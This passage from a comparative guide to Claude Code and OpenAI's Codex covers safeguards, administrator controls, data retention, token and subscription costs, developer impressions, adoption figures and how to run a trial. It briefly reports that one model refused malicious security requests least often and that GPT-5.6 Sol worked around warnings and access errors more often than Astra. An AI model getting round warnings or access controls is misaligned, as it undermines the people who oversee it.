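The summary of Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 describes tests in Claude Code without the production safeguards. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It may simply be more willing to help with security requests of every kind, which would make its safeguards more important. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's Daybreak figures, which measure how much work gets done with safeguards in place.

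Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on prompt-injection tests, with a qualification about following malicious instructions. Opus 5's perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test may not apply to Opus 5.5.

### What an employer can control

In both products, administrators can set limits that developers can't override. In Claude Code, they can choose the starting mode, turn off auto mode or bypass mode, and list the company's trusted repositories and services so that the classifier doesn't treat them as unknown. If administrators choose Manual as the starting mode, developers can still switch to auto mode unless it has been turned off.

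Codex administrators can restrict the sandbox modes and decide whether a person or Auto-review approves requests. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that combine rules for files and network addresses, so a company could let Codex read a payment project but not edit it. OpenAI requires the sandbox for its own staff and makes Codex ask before it contacts an unfamiliar website. Other companies could reasonably start with the same policy.

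Codex can also send a company records of prompts, approvals and tool results. This is off by default. When a company turns it on, Codex hides the text of prompts unless the company chooses to include it. Enterprise customers can separately receive alerts when OpenAI's monitor detects possible misbehaviour.

### Where the code goes

The sandbox controls what commands can reach, but the model still has to read the code, and in both products the model normally runs on servers outside the user's computer. The user's plan mainly determines whether the company may train on that code.

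Under the terms in force in late 2025, both companies could train on data from individual plans unless the user had turned this off. Anthropic's setting also covered Claude Code on Pro and Max. Anthropic kept data for up to five years if the user allowed training and normally for 30 days otherwise. Neither company trained by default on data from its business plans or its API. Companies change these terms, so a freelancer with a client's code should check the privacy setting before the first session.

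OpenAI offers some customers "zero data retention", and its monitoring of Astra keeps to those agreements. As a result, OpenAI can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

Claude Code also saves session transcripts on the developer's own machine, in the home directory, and these can include code or passwords that the agent read. Deleting the project folder doesn't remove them, so a developer who has to erase a client's code at the end of a contract needs to delete the transcripts too.

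## What a finished task costs

Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token as GPT-6 Sol and less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. The comparison can be quite different for a finished task, because some models need far fewer tokens than others and failed attempts also cost money.

### Token prices in September 2026

Developers who use the models through an API pay one price for text the model reads (input) and a higher one for text it writes (output). Caching adds two more prices. Storing text in the cache costs slightly more than normal input, but each later rereading costs only a small fraction of the input price. The table shows dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's own price list:

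| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5 | $0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $12.50 | $1.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.01 |

Sol costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for input and output, and the same for cache reads. Sonnet 5.5 has the same four prices as Sol.

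### The same session on three models

Suppose an agent adds the express-delivery option to the online shop. Over the session it writes 150,000 tokens of instructions, code and test results to the cache, rereads 3 million tokens from it, and produces 50,000 tokens of output.

| | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes (150,000) | $0.75 | $1.88 | $0.38 |
| Cache reads (3 million) | $0.60 | $3.00 | $0.60 |
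| Output (50,000) | $1.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | $2.35 | $7.38 | $1.48 |

Sol costs 37% less than Opus 5.5, rather than 50% less, because its cache reads are no cheaper. The gap shrinks as an agent rereads more.

The cache affects the cost more than the choice between these two models does. Without it, the Opus 5.5 session would cost $13.60. If a tenth of the reread text missed the cache and the program had to store it again, the session would cost $3.79. The $5 write price covers only five minutes of storage. Anthropic charges $8 for an hour of storage, which would bring the total to $2.80.

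OpenAI's bill can be slightly lower inside Codex. Its rate card for Enterprise customers who pay by the token has no charge for cache writes, so new text costs the normal input price. The session would then cost $7.00 on Astra and $1.40 on Sol.

These totals went out of date quickly. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in Codex a week after GPT-6 Sol, has half the cache-read price and would bring the session to $1.18. By 21 November, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cache reads. At those prices the session would cost $4.70, twice as much as on Opus 5.5.

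### How many tokens each model needs

The calculation assumes all three models use the same number of tokens, which they don't. Every price for Astra is exactly double that of the older Opus 5, so the same tokens would cost twice as much on Astra. But when Artificial Analysis ran both in their makers' agents, Astra cost about 30% less per task, so it must have used only about 35% as many tokens, weighted by price.

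If Astra also needed 35% as many tokens as Opus 5.5, the express-delivery session would cost $2.58 on Astra and $2.35 on Opus 5.5, which is close to a tie despite the large difference in token prices. The 35% is only a rough guide because it comes from a comparison with an older Claude model.

Token use also varies between models from the same company. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic charged the same per token for both.

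OpenAI made cost per task a large part of its case for Sol. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*, Sol at "xhigh" effort beat Opus 5 at maximum effort on AutomationBench, at 9% of the cost per task. Sol's prices are 40% of Opus 5's, so it must have used less than a quarter as many tokens. But Opus 5 is likely to be most expensive at maximum effort, and a buyer can't use the 9% figure to choose between Sol and Opus 5.5.

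Sol can lose its price advantage at high effort too. *GPT-6 Sol斩杀5.6全系* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng), advised against running Sol at maximum effort because the cost rises a lot for a small improvement, and the score falls on some benchmarks. Codex hides that setting by default. A developer who thinks a task needs maximum effort on Sol should probably try Astra instead.

### Anthropic's 40% saving

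Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. The claimed saving is in the total cost of a task at default settings, and it comes from both lower prices and fewer tokens. According to Franzen, the prices of input, output and cache writes all fell by 20%, while the price of cache reads fell by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens.

The express-delivery session would cost $3.69 on Opus 5 with the same token counts, so Opus 5.5's lower prices alone save 36%. To save 40%, Opus 5.5 would also need to use about 6% fewer tokens. In a session without cache reads, the lower prices would save 20%, and token use would have to fall by 25% to bring the total saving to 40%.

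If cache reads make up a share s of the bill on Opus 5, the price cuts save 20% + 40% × s, or 40% when s is one half. Vonk (2026), in a post on the blog SparkOne, relays Anthropic's statement that cache reads account for most of the cost of agentic and coding work. If so, the price cuts save more than 40% on such work, even if Opus 5.5 uses no fewer tokens. Anthropic's "typical workloads" may include a lot of work with less rereading, or its 40% figure may be cautious for coding agents.

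The evidence for lower token use consists mostly of examples Anthropic selected. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) describes an early tester who used Opus 5.5 to audit and fix a codebase of 200,000 lines in under three hours. Opus 5 took more than 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens. Together with the new prices, the lower token use would cut the bill by at least two thirds, but one tester's best result is weak evidence of the savings in an average week.

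Digital Matters found that Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5 at maximum effort, so a team that always runs Claude at that setting can expect its bill to rise after the upgrade. If the mix of tokens resembled that of the express-delivery session, Opus 5.5 must have used at least 57% more tokens than Opus 5.

### Requests above 272,000 tokens

OpenAI charges more for long API requests. When a request to Astra or Sol has more than 272,000 input tokens, input and cache prices double and the output price rises by half. The higher prices apply to the whole request, including the first 272,000 tokens. Anthropic's per-token prices for Opus 5.5 stay the same up to the model's full million-token window.

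The limit applies to each request, not to the whole session. The express-delivery session rereads 3 million tokens in total, but no single request comes near 272,000, so it avoids the surcharge.

Now suppose a much longer session has almost reached the limit. At the next step, the model rereads the session from the cache and writes 2,000 tokens:

| Text reread from the cache | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Sol |
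|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 tokens | $0.094 | $0.37 | $0.074 |
| 280,000 tokens | $0.096 | $0.71 | $0.142 |

An extra 10,000 tokens nearly doubles the cost of the step on both OpenAI models. Sol goes from 21% cheaper than Opus 5.5 to 48% more expensive. If every request in a session were above the limit, the tokens in the express-delivery example would cost $2.70 on Sol and $13.50 on Astra, but still $2.35 on Opus 5.5.

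The surcharge is unlikely to affect most Codex users. According to the Enterprise rate card, it doesn't apply to any Codex model when the user signs in with ChatGPT. It does apply to people who use Codex with their own API key, but Codex normally compacts a session on Astra, Sol or Luna before it reaches 272,000 tokens. The surcharge mainly affects developers who use the API in another program, where Astra has a context window of 1.05 million tokens.

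By 21 November, OpenAI's price list no longer showed separate long-context prices, so the surcharge in the September figures may no longer apply.

### When the cheapest attempt costs more

An agent that fails still uses tokens, and somebody has to find out that it failed. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by the success rate. At 50%, for example, a task takes two attempts on average. The expected cost of a finished task is then:

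**(model cost + human review cost) ÷ success rate**

Take an invented example in which a cheap model costs $1.20 an attempt and succeeds half the time, while a better one costs $2.35 and succeeds 60% of the time:

| Review cost per attempt | Cheap model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.40 | $3.92 |
| $4.55 | $11.50 | $11.50 |
| $20 | $42.40 | $37.25 |

The cheap model costs less per finished task if review is free, but more once review costs over $4.55 an attempt. For a developer whose time costs $60 an hour, that is about four and a half minutes of review. Reviewing a change to a checkout page would usually take longer, so the better model would cost less.

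A small difference in reliability can therefore outweigh a large difference in token prices. Suppose Sol costs $1.48 an attempt and succeeds half the time, and reviewing each attempt costs $10. A finished task would then cost about $23. Opus 5.5, at $2.35 an attempt, would match that with a success rate of just under 54%. Most of the outside benchmarks have margins of error of eight points or more, so they can't show whether Opus 5.5 has the four-point advantage it needs.

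If automatic tests reject every failed attempt, the developer reviews only the one that passes, so the expected cost is the model cost divided by the success rate, plus one review. In the invented example, the cheap model then costs $1.52 less, however much the review costs. Cheap models are therefore more attractive for jobs such as replacing an outdated function, where the existing tests catch most mistakes, than for wording a confirmation email, which a person has to read.

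The formula's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent, since agents tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of a team's tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, but retrying until every task succeeds would take an average of about 5.6 attempts per task, not two.

In that case, a task that has failed twice has a 99% chance of being one of the hard ones. Another attempt with the same model is probably a waste of money, and the developer should switch models, give clearer instructions or write the code by hand. However, an agent that sees why its last attempt failed may do much better than the formula predicts.

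The formula also leaves out the cost of failures that the reviewer misses. If an agent's code charges thousands of customers the wrong amount for express delivery, the refunds will cost far more than any difference in token costs.

### What the subscriptions include

Most individual developers can avoid paying per token by subscribing. Thomas's August forum post, *Codex versus Claude*, listed ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro at $20 a month each, and ChatGPT Pro and Claude Max 5x at $100 each.

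| Monthly price | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes, but without cloud jobs | No |
| $20 | ChatGPT Plus, including Astra | Claude Pro, including Opus 5.5 but not Fable 5.1 |
| $100 | ChatGPT Pro, with five times the Plus limits | Claude Max 5x, including some use of Fable 5.1 |

In May, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* also listed Pro with 20 times the Plus limits, and OpenAI now sells a $200 version of Pro. Anthropic lets Max subscribers use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable models, but Claude Pro subscribers have to upgrade or buy credits to use them. At $20, Codex users get OpenAI's top GPT-6 model, while Claude Code users get Anthropic's second most expensive one. This disadvantage is smaller than it sounds because Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work.

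A subscription has a usage limit for each five-hour period and another for each week. According to the software vendor Morph, a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to Astra in five hours, 15 to 150 to Sol, or 350 to 3,000 to Luna. The ranges are wide because the work per message varies, from correcting a spelling to building a new payment system. Local and cloud work share the same allowance.

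Astra costs five times as much per token as Sol, but a Plus subscription allows about a third as many messages with Astra as with Sol, so Astra is cheaper relative to Sol on the subscription than per token. It may also need fewer tokens per message. OpenAI counts use in Codex's Fast mode against the allowance at 2.5 times the normal rate, and use in Ultrafast mode at eight times.

### How the limits changed

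Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their usage limits several times in 2026, so older complaints and recommendations are unreliable. In May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the five-hour limits for Claude Code would double on Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. Anthropic also raised the weekly limits by 50% from 13 May to 31 August.

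OpenAI removed Codex's five-hour limits after releasing GPT-5.6, but Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported on 25 August that they were returning for Plus subscribers. Pro subscribers were exempt at the time. *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus* (Goel, 2026) reported that OpenAI reset the affected accounts' weekly usage the same day. Subscribers who reach a limit can wait for it to reset or buy credits.

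Anthropic again raised usage limits for Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers when it launched Opus 5.5 in September. Reed (2026), in *Anthropic Pushes Sonnet 5.5 With Claude Opus 5.5 at 40% Lower Cost*, says these were the five-hour limits. OpenAI reset Codex usage around the launch of Sol. This gave subscribers a one-time fresh allowance but did not raise their limit.

A higher five-hour limit helps someone who works intensively for one afternoon, but not a developer who already uses up the whole weekly allowance. If Anthropic let the summer promotion end as planned, that developer could use a third less each week in September than in August, despite the increase at the launch.

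### When a subscription is cheaper than paying per token

At API prices, the number of express-delivery sessions a month that would cost more than a subscription is surprisingly small:

| Model | Cost per session | Sessions to exceed $20 | Sessions to exceed $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | $2.35 | 9 | 43 |
| Astra | $7.38 | 3 | 14 |
| Sol | $1.48 | 14 | 68 |

A developer who gives Opus 5.5 a job of this size every other working day would already save money with Claude Pro. Someone who uses Astra for one job a week would save money with ChatGPT Plus. The $100 plans make sense for people who run several such sessions a day or keep reaching the limits of a $20 plan.

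The break-even point applies only if the plan allows enough sessions. Claude subscribers can check this by comparing the usage shown in their settings before and after a typical job. If one session uses 4% of the weekly limit, the plan allows 25 sessions a week, which would cost about $59 through the API. Three weeks at that rate would cost more through the API than a $100 plan.

Very heavy users have at times received far more usage than they paid for. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it said in a statement quoted by Willison that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. A business that depends on such generous usage risks having Anthropic or OpenAI reduce it, as both have done before.

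Paying per token suits people who use an agent only a few times a month, and automated jobs that can't stop for several hours when they reach a limit. It also suits short peaks in work. Plus and Pro subscribers can buy extra Codex credits during these peaks, but Free and Go users can't.

Large companies may not have a flat-rate option. Some of OpenAI's Enterprise agreements charge for every token used in Codex, and Anthropic has Enterprise seats that charge by consumption. For these customers, the cost of a task depends on the tokens it uses and the time spent on reviews, and the prices of the $20 and $100 plans are irrelevant.

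## How developers use the two agents, and how many do

Developers who used both agents in the summer of 2026 agreed that the two felt different, but sometimes disagreed about how. Adoption figures also conflict. OpenAI says tens of millions of people use Codex and a related product, while Claude Code came out far ahead in a survey of more than 15,000 developers.

### A week with both agents

In *Quick impressions*, Ghinda (2026), a Ruby programmer, lists ten observations from a week in August when he used Codex more than Claude. He found that Claude guessed what he might want beyond the request and did it, while Codex did what he asked and stopped at the first sign that it might be done.

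Suppose both agents had behaved this way on the shop's express-delivery option. Claude might have built a general system for adding couriers later, which nobody had requested and the developer would have had to remove. Codex might have added the €9.90 charge to the cart and the invoice but stopped before the confirmation email, so the developer would have had to ask for the rest.

Ghinda also gave both agents the same requirement and documents. Codex's solution was simpler, with fewer comments and new abstractions. Claude's was a bit more complex but handled cases that the simpler version presumably missed. Codex seemed to make the main changes faster, but then spent so long rerunning tests and reviewing its work that it saved no time overall.

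Codex made its worst mistake when Ghinda asked it to update a Git branch (a separate line of work) that built on another unfinished branch. Codex updated it from the project's main branch instead of the unfinished one, and the resulting pull request contained more than 4,000 added lines. Claude had understood this arrangement, but Ghinda had to explain it to Codex.

Other developers had already changed their minds about the agents that year. In May, *OpenAI Flips the Script* (2026), from the media company Every, reported that Codex had overtaken Claude Code in functionality within months, "at least for now". Dan Shipper, who runs Every, had made Codex his main tool for work, and a colleague offered advice on switching from Claude Code.

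A writer for the website Towards Data Science preferred Codex for finishing one hard task and Claude Code for managing many small ones. The writer complained that Claude talked too much, and that Codex made assumptions more readily and often forgot one of several tasks. The pseudonymous blogger claudenews (2026), in *The Claude Code vs Codex split is more about workflow than intelligence*, found this division of tasks plausible but suspiciously neat.

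These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Ghinda thought Codex stopped too soon, while the other writer valued it for finishing a hard problem. Ghinda also thought Claude, rather than Codex, guessed what the user wanted. Both may have described their own work accurately, but a buyer can't predict from their accounts which agent will take more initiative on a different project.

### Model, harness or habit

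Ghinda admits that his comparison was uneven. He still opened Claude when a bug felt urgent, and he says he did so because it was familiar, not because it was better. He had also turned some of his Claude sessions into skills and had not copied all of those skills to Codex.

That could explain his complaint that Codex kept switching between a browser login and the command-line tool when it used Jira, his issue tracker. Claude used Jira the way he preferred, based on previous sessions. A developer who had spent the year in Codex might have had the opposite experience.

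The table gives the most likely source of each difference. The entries are judgements, because neither writer ran the same model in both harnesses.

| What developers noticed | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Ghinda opens Claude when he is in a hurry | Habit |
| Claude uses Jira in the preferred way | Skills and earlier sessions |
| Codex handles logins to outside tools more smoothly | Harness |
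| Codex writes less code and fewer comments | Model, perhaps with help from the harness |
| Codex loses track of one of several tasks | Model, harness or the wording of the request |
| Codex stops early and Claude does extra work | Model or harness |

Codex's restraint in how much code it writes may come partly from its usual instructions, not only from the model. Those instructions resemble the ones OpenAI gave Astra on FrontierCode, such as to reuse existing code. If earlier GPT models also got these instructions, the same model might write more code in another program.

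The preference for Claude Code on many small jobs could also come from the harness, since Codex normally starts subagents only when told to. If a developer pastes five small jobs into one message, Claude Code may give each its own context window, while Codex may keep all five in one, where the model can more easily lose track of a job. A standing instruction in AGENTS.md to delegate separate jobs might remove much of this difference.

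### Do the summer impressions still apply?

All these accounts predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6. Few developers seem to have published detailed accounts of using the September models in both agents yet, so the summer accounts are most useful as a list of things to look for in a trial.

General opinion of the models has changed over the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote in October that people had disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while Astra was impressive. He thought the practical quality of Anthropic's models had suffered for a time, and that this had contributed to the company's slower growth in the third quarter. A developer who left Claude Code in the summer may therefore have been reacting to models that Anthropic has since replaced.

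Specific behaviors can change just as quickly. In OpenAI's tests, Astra worked around warnings and access errors far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so an August complaint that Codex makes risky assumptions could easily be out of date.

FrontierCode 2.0 also gives little support to the belief that Codex stops early. It tests thoroughness, and Astra came close to Opus 5.5 on it. A model that usually stopped halfway should have done much worse. But the benchmark didn't run Astra in Codex, so Codex's harness could still make it stop sooner.

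### Which agent leads

Journal du Net's claim that the two companies' products differ in adoption is correct, but the leader depends on the measure:

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users, October 2026 | – | Over 40 million, including ChatGPT Work | Probably Codex |
| Annualised revenue, early 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | About $1 billion | Claude Code |
| Pull requests on public GitHub, June 2026 | 4.2 million | 5.1 million | Codex |
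| Weekly package downloads, June 2026 | 9.4 million | 10.3 million | Codex |
| Professional developers using it, May to July 2026 | 39% | 16% | Claude Code |

Most of these figures are from before the September releases, because the two companies rarely publish the same measure for the same month.

### Who counts as a Codex user

In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as in February. About 20% were knowledge workers rather than developers, which leaves roughly 4 million developers. The number of knowledge workers was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

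The count became much harder to interpret in July, when OpenAI started combining Codex with ChatGPT Work, its agent for research, documents and other office tasks. According to *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, OpenAI didn't explain whether "active" meant daily or weekly, or what someone had to do to be counted. The boundary between the two products is also unclear, because both can read files, use tools and carry out long tasks.

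OpenAI was offering free extra usage at the time. When the combined count reached 6 million, the company reset usage allowances and temporarily removed the five-hour limits on its Plus, Business and Pro plans. It gave out another reset at 7 million and refreshed everyone's allowance at 8 million. Some of the growth may have come from people who tried an agent because of these offers.

By 21 August the count had reached 20 million. *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), published in October by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (Synced), gives a later combined total of more than 40 million weekly users. That figure comes from a history of Codex that Shipper wrote with Codex's help.

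It is hard to estimate from this total how many developers use Codex. OpenAI's figures are compatible with their number having doubled since June to 8 million or quadrupled to 16 million. Users doing other kinds of work would number 32 million (80%) in the first case and 24 million (60%) in the second.

Anthropic has been even less specific about Claude Code. In February it reported that weekly users had doubled since 1 January, but gave no total. *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), put Codex below 1 million weekly users in the first quarter and at less than 25% of Claude Code's number, but gave no source for the comparison. If the comparison is right, Codex began the year far behind, and its present lead comes from growth since then.

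虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) cites estimates from an outside tracker, TickerTrends, that also show Codex growing faster, by 20.8% against 5.2% for Claude Code in the four weeks to 10 August. But OpenAI's own count of active Codex users rose from 9 million on 16 July to 20 million on 21 August, so TickerTrends was probably measuring something else. Its estimates are better evidence that Codex grew faster than of how much faster it grew.

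### Users are not revenue

OpenAI includes Codex in its free ChatGPT plan, while Claude Code starts at $20 a month. OpenAI's user count therefore includes people who don't pay for a subscription, such as a student who tries Codex once a week.

Spending also varies widely among paying customers. Non-coding users on Claude's Enterprise plan average less than $75 a month, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If a company spends $600 a month on one developer who runs Claude Code all day, that developer brings in as much revenue as eight such users, or 30 people on a $20 plan.

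The latest official revenue figure for Claude Code seems to be from February, when Anthropic (2026) reported a run rate of over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. Businesses accounted for over half of it, according to Mentat's digest of the announcement. As Willison explains, a run rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Claude Code had earned something like $210 million in a month.

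Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* gives an outside estimate of about $1 billion for Codex's annualised revenue in January. On that estimate, Claude Code was clearly ahead, even allowing for the extra month.

Claude Code's revenue has probably grown several times over since February. 虎嗅网 puts it at more than $14 billion by June, again without a source. Anthropic's total run rate allows another rough estimate. It rose from $14 billion in February to about $81 billion on 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Claude Code made up about 18% of the February total. At the same share, its October run rate would be about $14.5 billion, but the share may well have changed.

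OpenAI has published no comparable revenue figure for Codex. Codex's revenue is mixed in with ChatGPT subscriptions, business contracts and API use, and separating it would require an arbitrary rule. If someone pays $20 for ChatGPT Plus and uses Codex twice a month, OpenAI could count all of the $20 as Codex revenue, or almost none. Claude Code probably still leads on revenue, but the public evidence for this is mostly from early 2026.

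### Pull requests and commits on GitHub

*Claude Code vs OpenAI Codex*, by the tracking site Amplifying, is one of the few direct comparisons of the agents' output. It credits Claude with 12.5 million commits on public GitHub and Codex's cloud service with 5.1 million pull requests, using figures from around June. The first number is about two and a half times the second, but commits and pull requests are different units, so the ratio doesn't measure relative productivity.

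But a commit is one saved set of changes, and a pull request can contain many commits. An agent might save the express-delivery option in six commits, for the cart, the invoice, the email and so on, and then open a single pull request. Counting pull requests for both agents reverses the ranking, with 5.1 million for Codex and 4.2 million for Claude Code.

Both counts also miss a lot of work. Claude Code adds a line crediting Claude to each commit by default, but users can turn this off. When Codex works on a developer's own machine, its changes usually appear under the developer's name, so Amplifying can count little besides Codex's cloud jobs. A change to either default could move these totals by millions even if usage stayed the same. Neither count includes private repositories, where companies keep most of their commercial code.

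Codex's public pull requests mostly seem to come from small or personal projects. Between 31 August and 25 October, users merged 86% of them. In a sample from August, half of the merged requests were merged within eight minutes, and only 3.5% of merged requests had any review recorded on GitHub. In projects owned by companies or with at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks), people reviewed 28.6% of merged requests. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how professional teams use Codex.

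The pull requests also cover a tiny part of Codex's use. Amplifying estimated that there were 293,000 Codex pull requests in the week to 8 November, and people in its latest sample had opened about two each. At that rate, at most about 150,000 people opened that week's requests, less than 0.4% of the 40 million users OpenAI counts.

Even the weekly estimate is uncertain, and Amplifying itself gives it only medium confidence. The site also checked 3,652 of the most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found none marked as Codex's, which is hard to reconcile with hundreds of thousands a week.

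### Package downloads

Developers can install the terminal version of either agent from npm, a public library of JavaScript software that publishes download counts. In June, Amplifying's adjusted figures were 10.3 million downloads a week for Codex and 9.4 million for Claude Code. Codex's unadjusted count for 18 to 24 September, the week Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol came out, was 18.9 million.

These numbers count installations, many of them by machines. A company that tests its software 500 times a day and installs a fresh copy of Codex each time would produce 3,500 downloads a week, even if only ten developers worked there. A developer who uses only the desktop app would add none.

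In June, Codex had about twice as many weekly npm downloads as the number of weekly users OpenAI reported, even though many of those users never used npm. Updates probably explain some of the excess, because a developer who installs three new versions in a week counts as three downloads.

Automation can badly distort the download count. For one week from 30 April, daily downloads of Codex jumped from under a million to between 13 and 46 million, then quickly fell back. Amplifying attributes the jump to automated systems. Excluding it removes about 201 million of the 675 million downloads recorded by early November, or 30%.

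Given errors of that size, Codex's 10% lead in June means very little. Codex's growth is more informative. Amplifying's adjusted figure for Codex, a four-week average that leaves out the spring spike, rose from 10.3 million a week in June to 17.7 million in early November. OpenAI's user count also rose.

### What the surveys asked, and whom

The best recent estimates of how many developers use each agent come from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, which surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. Bogdanov, in *AI Coding Agents*, reports that 39% used Claude Code, 21% used GitHub Copilot and 16% used Codex. Claude Code was the main AI coding tool for 31% of developers.

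Codex had grown faster from a much lower base. A JetBrains survey in January had put its usage at 3% and Claude Code's at 18%. By the summer, Claude Code's lead had widened from 15 to 23 percentage points, but it had gone from having six times as many users as Codex to about two and a half times as many.

The survey ended in July, just as OpenAI's user count began to climb steeply, and Codex has probably gained on Claude Code since. Claude Code's lead in the summer was too large to be explained by sampling error, but it doesn't show which agent was ahead after the September releases.

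Vaughan (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Adoption in 2026*, explains that the invitations to JetBrains's January survey didn't mention AI, so they were less likely to attract AI enthusiasts. JetBrains weighted the answers by region, coding experience and familiarity with its own products. If developers with little experience were underrepresented, for example, each of their answers counted for more.

However, those weights were set to match JetBrains' own 2025 survey. If that survey had the wrong mix of developers, the weighted results would have the same error. JetBrains also sells AI coding tools, but it has no obvious reason to favour Claude Code over Codex.

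The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, also found Claude Code to be the most used AI coding tool in its 2026 survey. According to COR Summit's *Claude Code overtakes Copilot*, 75% of respondents at small startups used it. At companies with more than 10,000 employees, Copilot was more common, at 56%. COR Summit suggests that large companies choose tools through purchasing departments and existing contracts, while developers at startups choose for themselves.

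With differences that large, a survey's result can depend on who it reaches. Suppose 75% of developers at startups use Claude Code and 25% of developers elsewhere do. A survey in which half the respondents work at startups would report 50%, and one in which a fifth do would report 35%, even if both were conducted honestly.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In April, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) asked, "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" Daily use was 37% among all respondents, up from 14% in 2025, and 40% among developers. A few months later, JetBrains found that 68% of developers used coding agents daily. Rapid growth may explain part of that gap, but the two surveys also had different respondents and questions, and some respondents may not think of a coding assistant as an "agent".

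Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* documents that Stack Overflow's larger annual survey changed its question and its sample in 2026. Stack Overflow asked whether people used "AI tools or AI agents" in their role at work, and which kinds. It also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data now counts people who create code as a primary part of their job. A rise or fall from 2025 could therefore come from these changes rather than from a change in developers' use of AI. Neither question separates Claude Code from Codex.

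### Developers who use both

There seems to be no published figure for how many developers use both agents. In the JetBrains results, 16% of developers had used Codex, so the share who had used both could be anywhere from zero to 16%. If using one agent made no difference to the chance of using the other, the overlap would be 39% of 16%, or about 6%.

The real figure could be higher than that, because developers who enjoy trying new tools probably try both, or lower, because many employers pay for only one. Claude Code was used by 39% of developers and was the main tool for 31%, so about a fifth of its users relied mainly on something else. For some of them that was presumably Codex, but it may also have been Copilot or Cursor.

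Using both has become easier. JetBrains (2026) lets developers run Codex in its editors with a ChatGPT subscription or an API key, and is testing an environment called Air that combines several agents in one workflow. The two cheapest paid plans together cost $40 a month. Ghinda's week suggests that upkeep may be a bigger burden than price, because he tried to keep the two agents equally equipped and still ended up with more skills in Claude.

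## How to run your own comparison

Developers who compared the two agents on their own work often disagreed, partly because they chose which jobs each agent got. A team can avoid that bias by giving both agents the same tasks, drawn from work it has already completed, under the same conditions. About 20 tasks is practical for most teams. Before the first run, the team should write down what result would make it switch, such as ten minutes less review per task. Otherwise people will probably find a reason to keep the agent they already like.

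### Choose finished tasks and check their tests

The best tasks are changes the team merged in recent months, because somebody has already worked out the correct result. The shop's express-delivery option could be one. For each task, the team needs the code as it was before the change, a description of the job and the tests that came with the change.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex this way, using older models and 17 merged pull requests from three open-source projects. It included only pull requests that came with tests, changed several files or more than 50 lines, and needed no outside accounts.

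Taking every fifth suitable pull request gives a fairer sample than picking memorable ones. A team that collects tasks its current agent failed will make the other agent look better. Tasks that one of the agents wrote can also favour that agent, so the team should leave them out.

Many tests have flaws that are easy to miss. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in a widely used benchmark. In 141 of them, the main problem was that the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. For example, the shop's test might expect the label "Express" when the instructions don't give a label. The usual sign of this problem is that both agents fail the same check with the same reasonable answer.

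You can quickly catch many other faults by checking that the merged change passes the tests and that the original code fails them. Dan and colleagues also had an engineer write the change from the revised instructions alone, without having seen the original solution. This is too much work for every task in a small trial, but worth doing for any task that both agents fail.

### Hide the later history

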